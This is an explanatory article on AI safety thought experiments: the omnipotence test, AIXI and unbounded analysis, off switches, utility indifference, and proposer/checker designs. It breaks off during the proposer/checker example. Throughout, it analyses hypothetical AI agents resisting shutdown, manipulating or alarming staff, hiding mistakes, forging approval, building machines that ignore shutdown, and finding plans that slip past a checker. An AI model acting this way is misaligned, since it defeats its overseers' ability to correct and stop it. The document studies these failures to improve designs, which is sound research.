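# The omnipotence test and unbounded analysis: judging AI safety designs by imagining unlimited power and unlimited computation

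## What the two tests ask, and the ideal agent they use

The omnipotence test and unbounded analysis are thought experiments that researchers in AI safety use to judge designs for AI systems, often before anyone has built them. AI safety is the study of how to keep such systems from doing harm their makers did not intend. In each thought experiment, researchers imagine removing a limit that every real machine has and work out what the design would do. The omnipotence test removes limits on power and unbounded analysis removes limits on computation, so a result from one may not hold in the other.

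The omnipotence test, or omni test, is the question of whether an AI design would stay safe, or at least fail safely, if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. Failing safely means stopping, pausing or asking when conditions leave the range that people approved. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, proposes that designers treat as a bug any destructive behaviour they can predict under unlimited power, however unlikely that power is. A shop assistant who leaves the till alone only because he does not know the code would fail a similar test, even if he never learned the code and never took any money.

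Unbounded analysis means working out how to solve a problem, or how a program would behave, if computing power were unlimited. For example, a van driver with twenty parcels might want the shortest route. With unlimited computing power, a program could list every possible order of the addresses, add up the distances for each, and keep the shortest. Twenty addresses have about 2.4 quintillion orders, so a computer that checked a billion every second would need some 77 years. The method is too slow for the driver to use, but it defines the right answer, so anyone looking for a faster method knows what that method has to find or come close to.

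### Power, knowledge and computation

The omnipotence test assumes both unlimited power to act and complete knowledge, while unbounded analysis assumes only unlimited computation.

In ordinary life these come apart all the time. Someone who has somehow seen tomorrow's lottery numbers but has no money for a ticket has knowledge without power. A beginner at chess sees the whole board, knows all the rules and may make any legal move, and is short only of calculation. And no amount of calculation will reveal the contents of a sealed envelope. (The separation is not perfectly clean. A being that knew literally every fact would also know the answer to every sum, so complete knowledge, taken at its word, already contains whatever unlimited computation could deliver. Nothing similar holds in the other direction.)

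In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the ideal agent described below, Hutter (2003) notes that unlimited computation would make it trivial to play perfect chess, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has stated those problems exactly. If the agent's designer knows exactly how the world will respond to every action, and the agent has finitely many actions and a finite life, the designer can check every possible way of behaving in advance and choose the best. Hutter says that assuming a known environment makes the problem trivial, but he calls the assumption unrealistic.

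An agent can have all the computing power it could use and still be ignorant because it has seen very little. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot with such an agent as its brain. The robot starts with essentially no knowledge of our world and has to learn vision, language and movement from scratch. Hutter expects that it would just run out of battery without a teacher to guide it at first.

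No real system has unlimited power, knowledge or computation. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress that even a system far more capable than large groups of human experts would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Moving matter takes time and energy, which limits power. Measurements have finite precision and many experiments can run only as fast as the processes they study, which limits knowledge. Some problems take more steps than any physical computer can perform. The report adds that it is hard to forecast from these limits what such a system could do, such as whether it could cure ageing.

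### Agents, rewards and proxies

The textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* defines an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting. An agent can be a robot or a program that acts only on other software. Its environment is whatever it acts in, which may include other agents.

In each cycle of the mathematical model, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far the history. They define a policy, the agent's complete plan of behaviour, as a function that assigns an action to each possible history. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over its life.

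The designers choose where the reward comes from. In chess it can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, which directly measures what the designers want. Outside games it is usually a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Hutter suggests rewarding his humanoid robot for its battery level, the condition of its body parts and a teacher's approval. People can measure all of these, but a robot could score well on each of them without being useful to anyone.

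### AIXI's equation

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent and the standard case in unbounded analysis. It weighs every computable account of its environment by simplicity and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. "Computable" here means that some computer program could generate the environment's responses. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its definition fits on one line, which Hutter gives as follows:

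$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[\, r_k + \cdots + r_m \,\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols mean this:

- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, the observation and the reward in cycle $k$.
- $q$ is a computer program, and each program is one hypothesis about how the environment works.
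- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is the string of observations and rewards that comes out when $U$ runs $q$ and the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program $q$ in bits, so $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is a weight that shrinks as programs get longer.
- $\sum$ stands for adding up, $\max$ for taking the largest value, and $\arg\max$ for the action that gives the largest value.

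The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum collects the weights of all programs that reproduce the history so far and also produce one particular imagined future. The square bracket holds the total reward in that future. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs then work through the cycles in order: at the agent's own moves the formula takes the best option, and at the environment's moves it averages over the possible responses according to their weights. Hutter compares this with the way a chess program alternates between its own best move and the opponent's reply. (Strictly, the weights do not add up to one. Dividing them all by the same total would turn them into probabilities, and since that total is the same for every action it cannot change which action wins.)

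The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the core of the Solomonoff prior, the probability that AIXI gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. This weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses the hypothesis. Leike and Hutter describe the prior for strings of data as the probability that the universal machine, fed random bits as if from a fair coin, produces output that begins with that data. Ten tosses have a one in 1,024 chance of spelling out a particular ten-bit program, and each further bit halves that chance because one more toss has to come out right.

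Once we fix the machine $U$, the lifetime $m$ and the possible actions and percepts, the formula determines what AIXI does, except when actions tie for best. This is much of AIXI's appeal for unbounded analysis, because two people who disagree about how it would behave can work out the answer from the formula.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose an agent faces two levers and has two cycles remaining. In each of the three cycles so far, it pulled the left lever and received a reward of 1.

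The agent first discards every program whose output does not match the history, however short the program is. An 8-bit program in which neither lever ever gives a reward would start with more weight than any longer program, but the first pull rules it out. Suppose two programs remain. (For AIXI itself, infinitely many would remain, and a 10-bit program is far too short to do anything interesting; these numbers just keep the arithmetic simple.) In the 10-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the left lever also gives 1, but the right lever gives 4. Both programs fit the history perfectly because the agent has never pulled the right lever.

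The 10-bit program gets a weight of $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, and the 12-bit program gets $2^{-12}$, or 1/4,096. The ratio is 4 to 1, so the shorter program has a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. The ratio depends only on the difference in length, so it would be the same for programs of 1,000 and 1,002 bits. The penalty for extra length grows quickly, and a program 20 bits longer than another gets less than a millionth of its weight.

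Now the agent searches over its possible actions. If it pulls the left lever first, it gets 1 and learns nothing, so its best next move is to pull left again, for a total of 2. If it pulls the right lever first, there is an 80% chance that it gets nothing, learns that the right lever is worthless, and switches to the left one for a total of 1. There is a 20% chance that it gets 4, pulls right again, and finishes with 8. The expected total from pulling right first is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, which is more than 2, so the agent pulls the right lever.

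With only one cycle left, the agent would instead stay with the left lever, because the right lever would be worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the left a certain 1. Giving up expected reward for information is worthwhile only while there is time to use it. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity, since its search already gives exploratory actions a high value, but only when what the agent might learn would raise its later rewards.

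The levers also show that an agent of this sort can still be ignorant because it lacks data. It has already extracted everything its three observations contain, so more computing would leave the odds at 4 to 1, while one pull of the right lever would settle the question. Solomonoff's method learns fast from the data it gets. Leike and Hutter cite a result for pure prediction, where the predictor only observes. If a predictor that knew the true source of the data would make $E$ errors in total, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E$ plus a term that grows no faster than the square root of $E$.

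AIXI is the best possible agent only in the sense that it earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. An agent built for a particular environment may well do better there.

### The Cartesian boundary

In the equation, an environment is a program $q$ that can only take in actions and put out observations and rewards, so it cannot alter the agent's internal workings. The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment except for its inputs and outputs. It is named after Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. In Hutter's formal set-up, the agent and the environment are two machines that share the tapes carrying actions and percepts but cannot read each other's working memory.

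A Cartesian agent's environment can affect it only by sending it data. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives two examples of events that this assumption rules out. A person can eat a mushroom that changes how they think as well as what they see, or drop an anvil on their own head, which ends their thinking. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison between such an agent and someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running the player. The assumption is not unique to AIXI; *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation of agent and environment as the typical assumption when reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward, deals with a single agent.

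### A trained model by comparison

Present-day AI systems are mostly trained models. A trained model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Its behaviour comes from adjusting those numbers on data or reward, not from hand-written rules. A large language model is first trained, mostly on text, to predict the next piece of text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers then turn this predictor into an agent by adding tools and software that turns its outputs into actions. The result lacks almost every part of AIXI, at least in explicit form. The model does not hold a list of programs with a weight for each, keep its whole history, or search every future to the end of its life. Genewein and colleagues do see a similarity, since training a very large predictor on internet text can count as an approximation, within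 finite resources, of the ideal predictor inside AIXI. They consider it an open question how much such models learn to plan from further training on reward. They also argue that AIXI, as a method of learning, should be compared with a network's architecture together with its training procedure, and that a finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already taken in the same training data.

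## The omnipotence test and how to apply it

In Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, designers imagine that their AI has unlimited knowledge and power but the same code. If the results would be bad, he asks why they wrote a program that would hurt them if it had enough knowledge and power.

A design passes if the AI stays aligned (still pursuing what its designers intended), causes no catastrophe even if it uses its new power badly, or fails safely. Accepting safe failure makes the test less demanding than its name suggests. Yudkowsky grants that perhaps no design could use unlimited power well, or even safely, but an AI could still detect that something very odd had happened, save its state to disk and stop.

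### The argument for the test

Yudkowsky's central claim is that an AI's safety should not depend on its designers' guesses about what it cannot know or do. A parent who keeps matches on a high shelf relies on such a guess, which fails once the child thinks of fetching a chair. AI designers are in a worse position than the parent because they have little basis for confidence about how powerful an advanced AI could become or how fast it could act.

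He also argues that a failure under extreme conditions exposes a more general flaw. Suppose NASA engineers discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and make a rocket's engines explode. They would call this a major bug even if the next such alignment was a century away, because correct code should not blow up the rocket, wherever the planets are. One bad case means that the code mishandles a whole class of cases.

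The analogy is imperfect because planets do line up eventually, whereas no AI will ever be omnipotent. A flaw that appeared only under omnipotence would do no harm, so the argument requires the flaw to appear at attainable levels of power too. This is often plausible, since an AI that would empty a bank's accounts if it were omnipotent would probably also do so if it came across the password.

Yudkowsky also argues that if an AI is looking for a way around a security measure, that is a bug, even when the designers feel sure it will find nothing. His reason is that the programmers chose what the computer spends its time on, and they could have chosen something else.

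### The non-adversarial principle

Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment, lists the omnipotence test under a broader design rule. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, a general AI and its human operators should be designed so that they never come into conflict. If the AI has an off switch, the designers should first consider how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. (An AI "wants" an outcome if its rule for choosing actions ranks that outcome above the alternatives.) The article compares the opposite approach to a toaster with a heating element and a tiny refrigerator that stops the bread from burning.

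The reasoning starts from the view that an AI chooses actions by searching through possible plans. Suppose designers keep an AI off the internet by leaving its computers unconnected, but the AI keeps searching for a way to connect. The designers are then hoping the search fails, so they have to out-think the AI. That is hard to do with confidence, because they can block only the routes they think of. One route people have thought of is for the AI to time its memory use so that the circuits emit mobile phone signals.

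The idea behind the omnipotence test appeared earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which ruled out safety methods that depend on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Yudkowsky thought such methods might work very well for a while but would fail completely in the long term. He explained the kind of caution he meant with the example of a toll bridge. Someone making a cautious forecast of the bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He argued that AI designers should think like the engineer and plan for a more powerful system than they expect. He conceded that enough cautious assumptions can make any problem impossible, but he expected that designing for them would often take less effort than people feared.

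### A procedure in four steps

Yudkowsky's article gives examples but no method. The steps below are a reconstruction from those examples:

1. List every premise in the case for the design's safety that has the form "it cannot do this" or "it will not find this out".
2. Negate each premise, first one at a time and then all together.
3. Under each new set of conditions, follow the design's own rule for choosing actions and see what it selects.
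4. Record whether the AI stays aligned, avoids catastrophe, fails safely or does none of these, and which premise made the difference.

Listing the premises is hard because people overlook options they would never consider taking. The article *real is rich* illustrates this with a real-world game of chess. A player who wants to win can make a good move, but also bribe the opponent with sweets, drug them, swap pieces while they look away or pay the referee. Such surprises do not require much intelligence. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

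Applying the test means working out what the design's own rule would lead it to do with unlimited power, though it is easy to imagine an all-powerful person's choices instead. A pocket calculator passes because nothing in its program compares outcomes, so it would still only do sums. A program that picks whichever action most raises its chance of winning at chess fails. With unlimited power, it would use bribes and drugs if they raised that chance at all, even without any ill will towards its opponent.

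The test applies strictly even to limits that designers have good reason to believe in. *real is rich* counts it as a violation to build an agent on the belief that its situation is an exception where it really has only a few simple options.

### A pause button

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose staff watch for unexpected gains in its power and press a pause button if they see one. This arrangement is safe only if the AI cannot gain power faster than the staff can react.

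Suppose that the staff need a minute to notice a warning and press the button, and that the AI gains a dangerous ability in ten seconds. For the other fifty seconds, nothing in its rule for choosing actions tells it to hold back. It goes on choosing whatever best serves its task, now with more to choose from, so the design fails. Yudkowsky would call this a bug even if the AI had never gained power sharply in the course of a whole day. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has objected to a related demand on the ground that the sudden imbalances it guards against are unlikely.)

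Yudkowsky's alternative is an AI that detects its own new capabilities and pauses until a programmer approves their use, so it no longer matters how quickly the staff respond.

He ends the example there, but the same test applies to the improved design, which assumes that the AI will notice every new capability and cannot forge the programmer's approval. If the designers have added the pause to an AI that otherwise maximises progress on its task, every pause slows it down, so an all-powerful version would have a reason to forge the approval or disable the detector. The design passes only if the AI's rule for choosing actions gives it no such reason. Designers of an off switch face the same difficulty.

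### Forbidden plans and approved plans

Designers can control what an AI plans by listing what it must not do or by listing what it may do. An AI with a list of forbidden plans is safe only if it will not find a harmful plan missing from the list.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* follows such an AI through a series of repairs. Its goal is human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for doing so. The AI turns to cocaine, and once they penalise every drug they know of, it starts planning research into a new one. They forbid it to drug people by force, so it plans a separate machine to do the job, then considers paying humans to do it, and finally plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin. After one more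 penalty, it goes back to helping with the rubbish and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and notices that it could alter human brains directly.

Each repair leads to a near-copy of the forbidden plan because whatever made that plan score well usually makes similar plans score well too. Suppose the AI scores heroin at 90, cocaine at 88 and jokes at 20. The penalty lowers heroin to −10 but leaves cocaine at 88, so cocaine becomes the highest-scoring plan.

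The article gives three conditions under which designers should expect this pattern:

- The AI chooses plans by their results, so that a substitute with the same results is just as attractive.
- The setting is too complicated for anyone to list all the substitutes. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, designers could forbid the centre square and check that no other square does the same job.
- The designers cannot state exactly what they value. The rules of chess define a win exactly, so a chess program needs no endless list of exceptions to tell it what winning means.

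Firms do something similar when a government bans a profitable practice and they switch to one that barely complies with the letter of the law. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about penalties for deception. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will look for ways to influence their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception.

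A commenter on Arbital's article accepts the reasoning but doubts that it matters much, because an AI that maximises a goal minus a list of exceptions looks so hopeless that sensible people would not build one. On that view, the example is an argument against one kind of AI, and designers can learn little from it about other kinds.

If an AI can carry out only plans on an approved list, a sudden increase in power gives it many new options, but it takes none of them until its users approve them. The hard part is deciding how far an approval extends. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses numbers to illustrate the problem. Someone has a category in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also admits 9 to the power of 999, which is nothing like the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and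 admits much less, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" admits even less. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits nothing new, so it is useless to an AI that has to make something for the first time.

The article applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five good ones. If it learned the broadest rule that fitted its examples, its designers would have to show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin, then one with ricin, then one with radioactive iodine, and hope they had thought of everything. If it learned a narrow rule, it would stay close to the five good burritos, none of which contained poison. A planner that works the same way would buy ingredients and cook them rather than invent a machine that assembles burritos from molecules. If an unusual step seemed better, it could flag the step and ask the user.

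Limiting an AI to approved plans still relies on a premise that the omnipotence test can negate, namely that nothing harmful lies inside the approved boundary. In the number example, "odd numbers between 3 and 19" includes 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17, and nobody asked about any of them. A weak search might never land on a bad one, but an all-powerful search for some special property will find it if it is there. Arbital's article similarly warns that even a narrow rule might admit some dangerous cases under strong enough pressure. In another of its examples, a cautious AI that wants people to smile avoids inventing new drugs but may still give them heroin, which already exists. Approving plans therefore works better than forbidding them when the AI's options suddenly widen, but it passes the test only if the boundary excludes everything harmful.

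### An off switch

An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without an instinct for survival, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. A safety case that relies on the off switch therefore assumes, for example, that the AI can't disable the switch or talk the staff out of using it. Under the omnipotence test, we suppose it can do both, and the AI then disables the switch.

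Designers might respond by writing the shutdown into the AI's code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* points out that an AI able to edit its own code would then delete that part, since running it means less coffee. Changing the AI's goal looks more promising, but the *Non-adversarial principle* article shows how each change produces a new incentive:

- If the goal includes having a shutdown button, the AI wants the button to exist but wants nobody to press it.
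- If the goal includes letting people press the button when they want to, the AI wants them not to want to.
- If the goal includes shutting down after a press, the AI wants to build a second agent beforehand that will fetch the coffee anyway.

An AI that looks for the best account of the world will tend to include the button in that account, because the button is part of the world. The designers would therefore probably struggle to build an AI that never thinks about the button.

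Leaving the AI unsure of its goal does not solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction and learn from people what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by showing dissatisfaction. The agent may instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist being switched off before it has drugged people.

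#### Setting a value on shutdown

Soares and colleagues state the problem mathematically. They describe an agent by its utility function, which gives every outcome a number that shows how much the agent prefers it, and they look for a function with these properties:

- It gives the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
- It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
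- It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- In all other respects, the agent pursues its normal goal.

The obvious attempt is to use the normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and one that rewards shutting down if somebody does. The problem is how large to make the reward for shutdown.

Suppose a working day is worth 10 points to the agent and there is a 50% chance that the staff will press the shutdown button. The agent can cut that chance to 10% by hiding its mistakes or raise it to 90% by alarming people, but either action reduces the value of the working day by 1 point. If shutdown is worth 2 points, leaving the staff alone gives an expected 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points and hiding mistakes gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent hides its mistakes. If shutdown is worth 20 points, leaving the staff alone gives 15 and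 alarming them gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent alarms them to get itself switched off.

In this example the agent does not manipulate the staff as long as shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points. Soares and colleagues prove that such limits always exist, and that the range between them narrows as the agent loses fewer points by manipulating people. A reward of 9 points would look safe if manipulation lost the agent a full point, but would stop being safe if it lost the agent less than about 0.44. An omnipotent agent would lose nothing by manipulating the staff, so only a reward of exactly 10 would be safe. The test exposes a flaw here that nobody would see by watching a weaker version of the same agent.

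#### Utility indifference

Even a perfectly chosen reward would soon be wrong. If the agent won the lottery, its working day would be worth far more than 10 points and it would again have a reason to prevent a press, so the reward has to adjust automatically.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to the button. He imagined a guard with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to if it did not care whether the explosion happened.

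Soares and colleagues examine a version of this proposal in a model with three stages. The agent takes an action, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and takes a final action. Its utility function is:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin \mathrm{Press}\\[2pt] U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \mathrm{Press}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}\left[U_N \mid O\notin \mathrm{Press};\,a_1\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[U_S \mid O\in \mathrm{Press};\,a_1\right]$$

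The symbols mean this:

- $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the agent's first and final actions.
- $o$ is the observation that the agent makes in between, and $O$ stands for that observation while it is still uncertain. $\mathrm{Press}$ is the set of observations in which someone has pressed the button.
- $U_N$ is the normal utility function, and $U_S$ is the one that rewards shutting down.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average weighted by probability. A vertical bar means "given that".
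- $f$ is the adjustment that makes both cases equally good.

If the agent expects 10 points from normal work and 2 from shutting down, $f$ is 8 and shutdown is worth 10 in total. After the lottery win, normal work may be worth 1,000 points, so $f$ rises to 998 and the two options are still worth the same. The agent will not give up any points to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down properly after a press, because its first action has already fixed $f$, so $f$ cannot affect its choice of a final action.

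The formula gives the agent no reason to keep itself, or anything it builds, easy to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines obey the shutdown button loses the agent 0.01 points, and that a press is worth 2 points under $U_S$ if the machines stop and −1,000 if they do not. With obedient machines, the agent expects 9.99 points whether or not anyone presses the button. With disobedient ones, $f$ grows to 1,010 and offsets the loss of 1,000, so the agent expects 10 points. It therefore builds the disobedient machines. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however great the harm.

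The agent also has a reason to switch itself off after bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points if it comes up heads and nothing if it comes up tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin comes up tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin came up heads, so the unpressed case would be worth 10 points, and $f$ would make the pressed case worth 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 points instead of 5. It behaves as if a promise to switch itself off after tails could make the coin come up heads. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it.

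Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about "what if" questions might fix the problem with bad news. They are less hopeful about the formula itself, because until the shutdown button is pressed, it makes the agent behave exactly as its normal goal requires, and that goal puts no value on staying easy to switch off. They also assume a function $U_S$ that describes a safe shutdown, which nobody knows how to write. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely would keep parts of the agent running for days. They conclude that no known proposal has all the properties they want.

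#### Further repairs

Arbital's *Utility indifference* article describes several other attempts, including one that makes the agent plan as if the chance of a button press were always 25%, so that it sees no point in changing that chance. But suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then plans as if the chance of a hit were also 25%, and believes it has lowered the risk. By the same reasoning, it would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and expect to win three times out of four.

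Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested using the true probability of a press given the agent's action, and looking for an action that is still best under that probability. In the asteroid case there may be no such action, because each plan changes the probability in a way that makes a different plan best. In the full version of their proposal, the agent treats the press as if it had no causes, so it gains nothing by linking the button to the asteroid. But presses do have causes, so the agent may come to regard the actual world as almost impossible.

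Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied the narrower problem of whether a learning agent that people repeatedly interrupt will learn to avoid interruptions. Some agents, including AIXI and programs that use Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, do not. Both plan as if they will always take the best available action in the future, so an interruption does not make a situation look worse to them. Arbital's article calls this a kind of blindness and expresses doubt that a general AI would share it. In terms of the omnipotence test, the safety of these agents depends on their not finding out that people can interrupt them.

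A more recent proposal is to give an AI the goal of shutting itself down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) argues that such an AI would act as a tripwire, because if it ever worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off and harm nobody. An omnipotent version would do so at once, which counts as failing safely. The result changes if only some of the premises are false. An AI that cannot reach its own off switch but can influence the staff has a reason to manipulate them into using it, perhaps by doing harm. Goldstein discusses this objection, which comes from Soares and colleagues, and does not consider it very serious. Still, it shows why the procedure negates premises one at a time as well as all together, since a design that is safe with unlimited power can be dangerous with only a little.

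A commenter on Arbital's article questions the whole line of research. The commenter thinks an AI should accept correction out of something like intellectual humility, and that making it indifferent to a button treats only a symptom of lacking that humility.

### Outside barriers as a second line of defence

Designers can apply the test and still use locks and disconnected computers. Yudkowsky wants them to start by assuming that every barrier will fail, and to design an AI that would still be harmless or fail safely. They should then assume that this design has failed, and add barriers that could prevent a catastrophe if the AI's power is realistic. At this second stage it makes sense to estimate what the AI can actually do. His example is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, around the computers of an AI that should have no wish to send any.

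The *Non-adversarial principle* article compares such barriers to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they do not plan to let it melt down and rely on the shell to contain it. If an AI did try to escape, its designers should be as surprised as the engineers would be by a meltdown, and should look for the assumption that failed.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways of keeping an AI safe. Directing an AI means getting it to want the right things. Limiting it means that it does not think or act in areas where nobody has approved its goals. Opposing it, which is what barriers do, means trying to stop it from doing something it would otherwise do. The omnipotence test concerns directing and limiting. For example, designers should plan as if the AI will get internet access unexpectedly, so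 they need to build an AI that would leave the connection alone until someone approves its use. They can still install a switch that cuts the electricity, provided they do not rely on it.

Barriers can also fail because of the AI's attitude to them. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky suggests that in practice designers should aim for an AI that leaves safety measures alone, since one that was enthusiastic about them might try to improve them. Safety measures in the AI's own code are an exception, because an AI that did not care about them would tend to leave them out the next time it rewrote itself.

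Other researchers give barriers a larger role. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe and that developers will need defence in depth. This is often called the Swiss cheese approach, because each safety measure has holes but several together may leave no hole that goes all the way through. On this view, a safety measure may depend on a limit to the AI's power, as long as other measures cover the cases in which the limit fails. Yudkowsky also wants several layers, but he wants designers to build the first as if it were the only one. The research described here has not produced such a layer for the off switch. Designers who need an off switch now must therefore either keep the AI too weak to interfere with it or rely on barriers that fail the omnipotence test.

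## How much extra power must a safe design withstand?

The omnipotence test sets no upper limit on an AI's power, and it strengthens the whole AI at once. But an AI may have parts that do different jobs, and one part can improve faster than another. A design could stay safe however much its parts improve together and still fail when one improves more than the others.

### Gaps in power between parts

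In the comments on Yudkowsky's article about the test, a commenter, apparently Paul Christiano (a later participant calls him Paul), asks whether a design has to stay safe even if only one subsystem becomes omniscient. The reply reads as though Yudkowsky wrote it.

Christiano agrees that such a property would be nice to have, but he calls it ambitious and isn't convinced that it matters much. He expects that AI systems will by then be designing new AI systems and would notice a very large gap in normal operation. He anticipates the objection that if a design fails once the gap is large enough, there is little reason to trust that the real gap will be small enough. He doesn't find this compelling when designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

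Yudkowsky answers that the designers should have built the AI to detect when one part gets too far ahead and then limit that part, save everything to disk and stop, or fail safely in some other way. He asks what mechanism would otherwise keep the AI safe. The third participant points out that Christiano had called the situation unlikely, not safe.

The two therefore disagree mainly about where to spend effort. Designers should add a detector that is easy to build, even if large gaps are unlikely. If a detector would take years of research, its value depends on how likely large gaps are, and Christiano is right that this is an empirical question.

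MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gives an example of how a gap in capability between an agent's parts could do harm. One part of a simple agent forms beliefs and tries only to make them accurate. Another part chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the part that chooses actions becomes much more capable, it may try to fool the part that forms beliefs, just as a factory manager whose bonus depends on an inspector's reports might mislead the inspector instead of improving the factory. MIRI adds that the opposite gap might also end badly. It is also concerned about processes inside an agent that optimise for goals nobody intended, which designers will find hard to monitor if they do not know the processes exist.

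Closing the gap would not be enough either. Two doctors can each prescribe a drug that is safe on its own and still harm the patient because the drugs interact. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that aligned parts of an AI system do not always add up to an aligned whole, so a safety argument needs some further assumption. He expects Christiano to agree.

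### Three kinds of robustness to scale

Robustness to scale is the property that a safety design keeps working, or fails gracefully, when the AI or one of its parts becomes stronger or weaker. Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Scaling up.** The design does not depend on the AI being weak. Designers can check this by imagining that the AI really did maximise whatever it is optimising for. In one of Garrabrant's examples, designers expect an AI to do a task in a certain way, and it becomes clever enough to find a disastrous way that they never thought of. In another, they add restrictions so that the best way to reach the AI's goal has a side effect they like, and a stronger AI finds a way round the restrictions.
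- **Scaling down.** The design does not depend on the AI being strong. No design can keep working however weak the AI is, but it may be able to fail gracefully. Garrabrant's example is an AI that decides what to do by predicting people.
- **Relative scale.** The design does not depend on the AI's parts being about equally powerful. Garrabrant's example is an AI in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them.

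The omnipotence test is an extreme case of scaling up. It is also an extreme case of relative scale if we count an AI's human supervisors as part of the system, because the AI's power grows without limit while theirs stays the same.

### A proposer and a checker

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant has a proposer, which suggests plans, and a checker, which rejects harmful ones. One candidate plan in 100 is harmful and the checker catches 99% of those, so one candidate in 10,000 is harmful and gets through. The harmful plans that get through are also the most profitable, because they save money on safety in ways the checker overlooks. The AI carries out the most profitable plan that passes.

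At first the two parts are well matched, and the proposer considers 10 candidates for each decision. The chance that at least one of them is harmful and gets past the checker is $1 - 0.9999^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Then the proposer becomes much faster and considers 100,000 candidates while the checker stays the same, and the chance rises above 99.99%. The checker still catches 99% of harmful plans, but the plant is now almost certain to carry out one that the checker missed.

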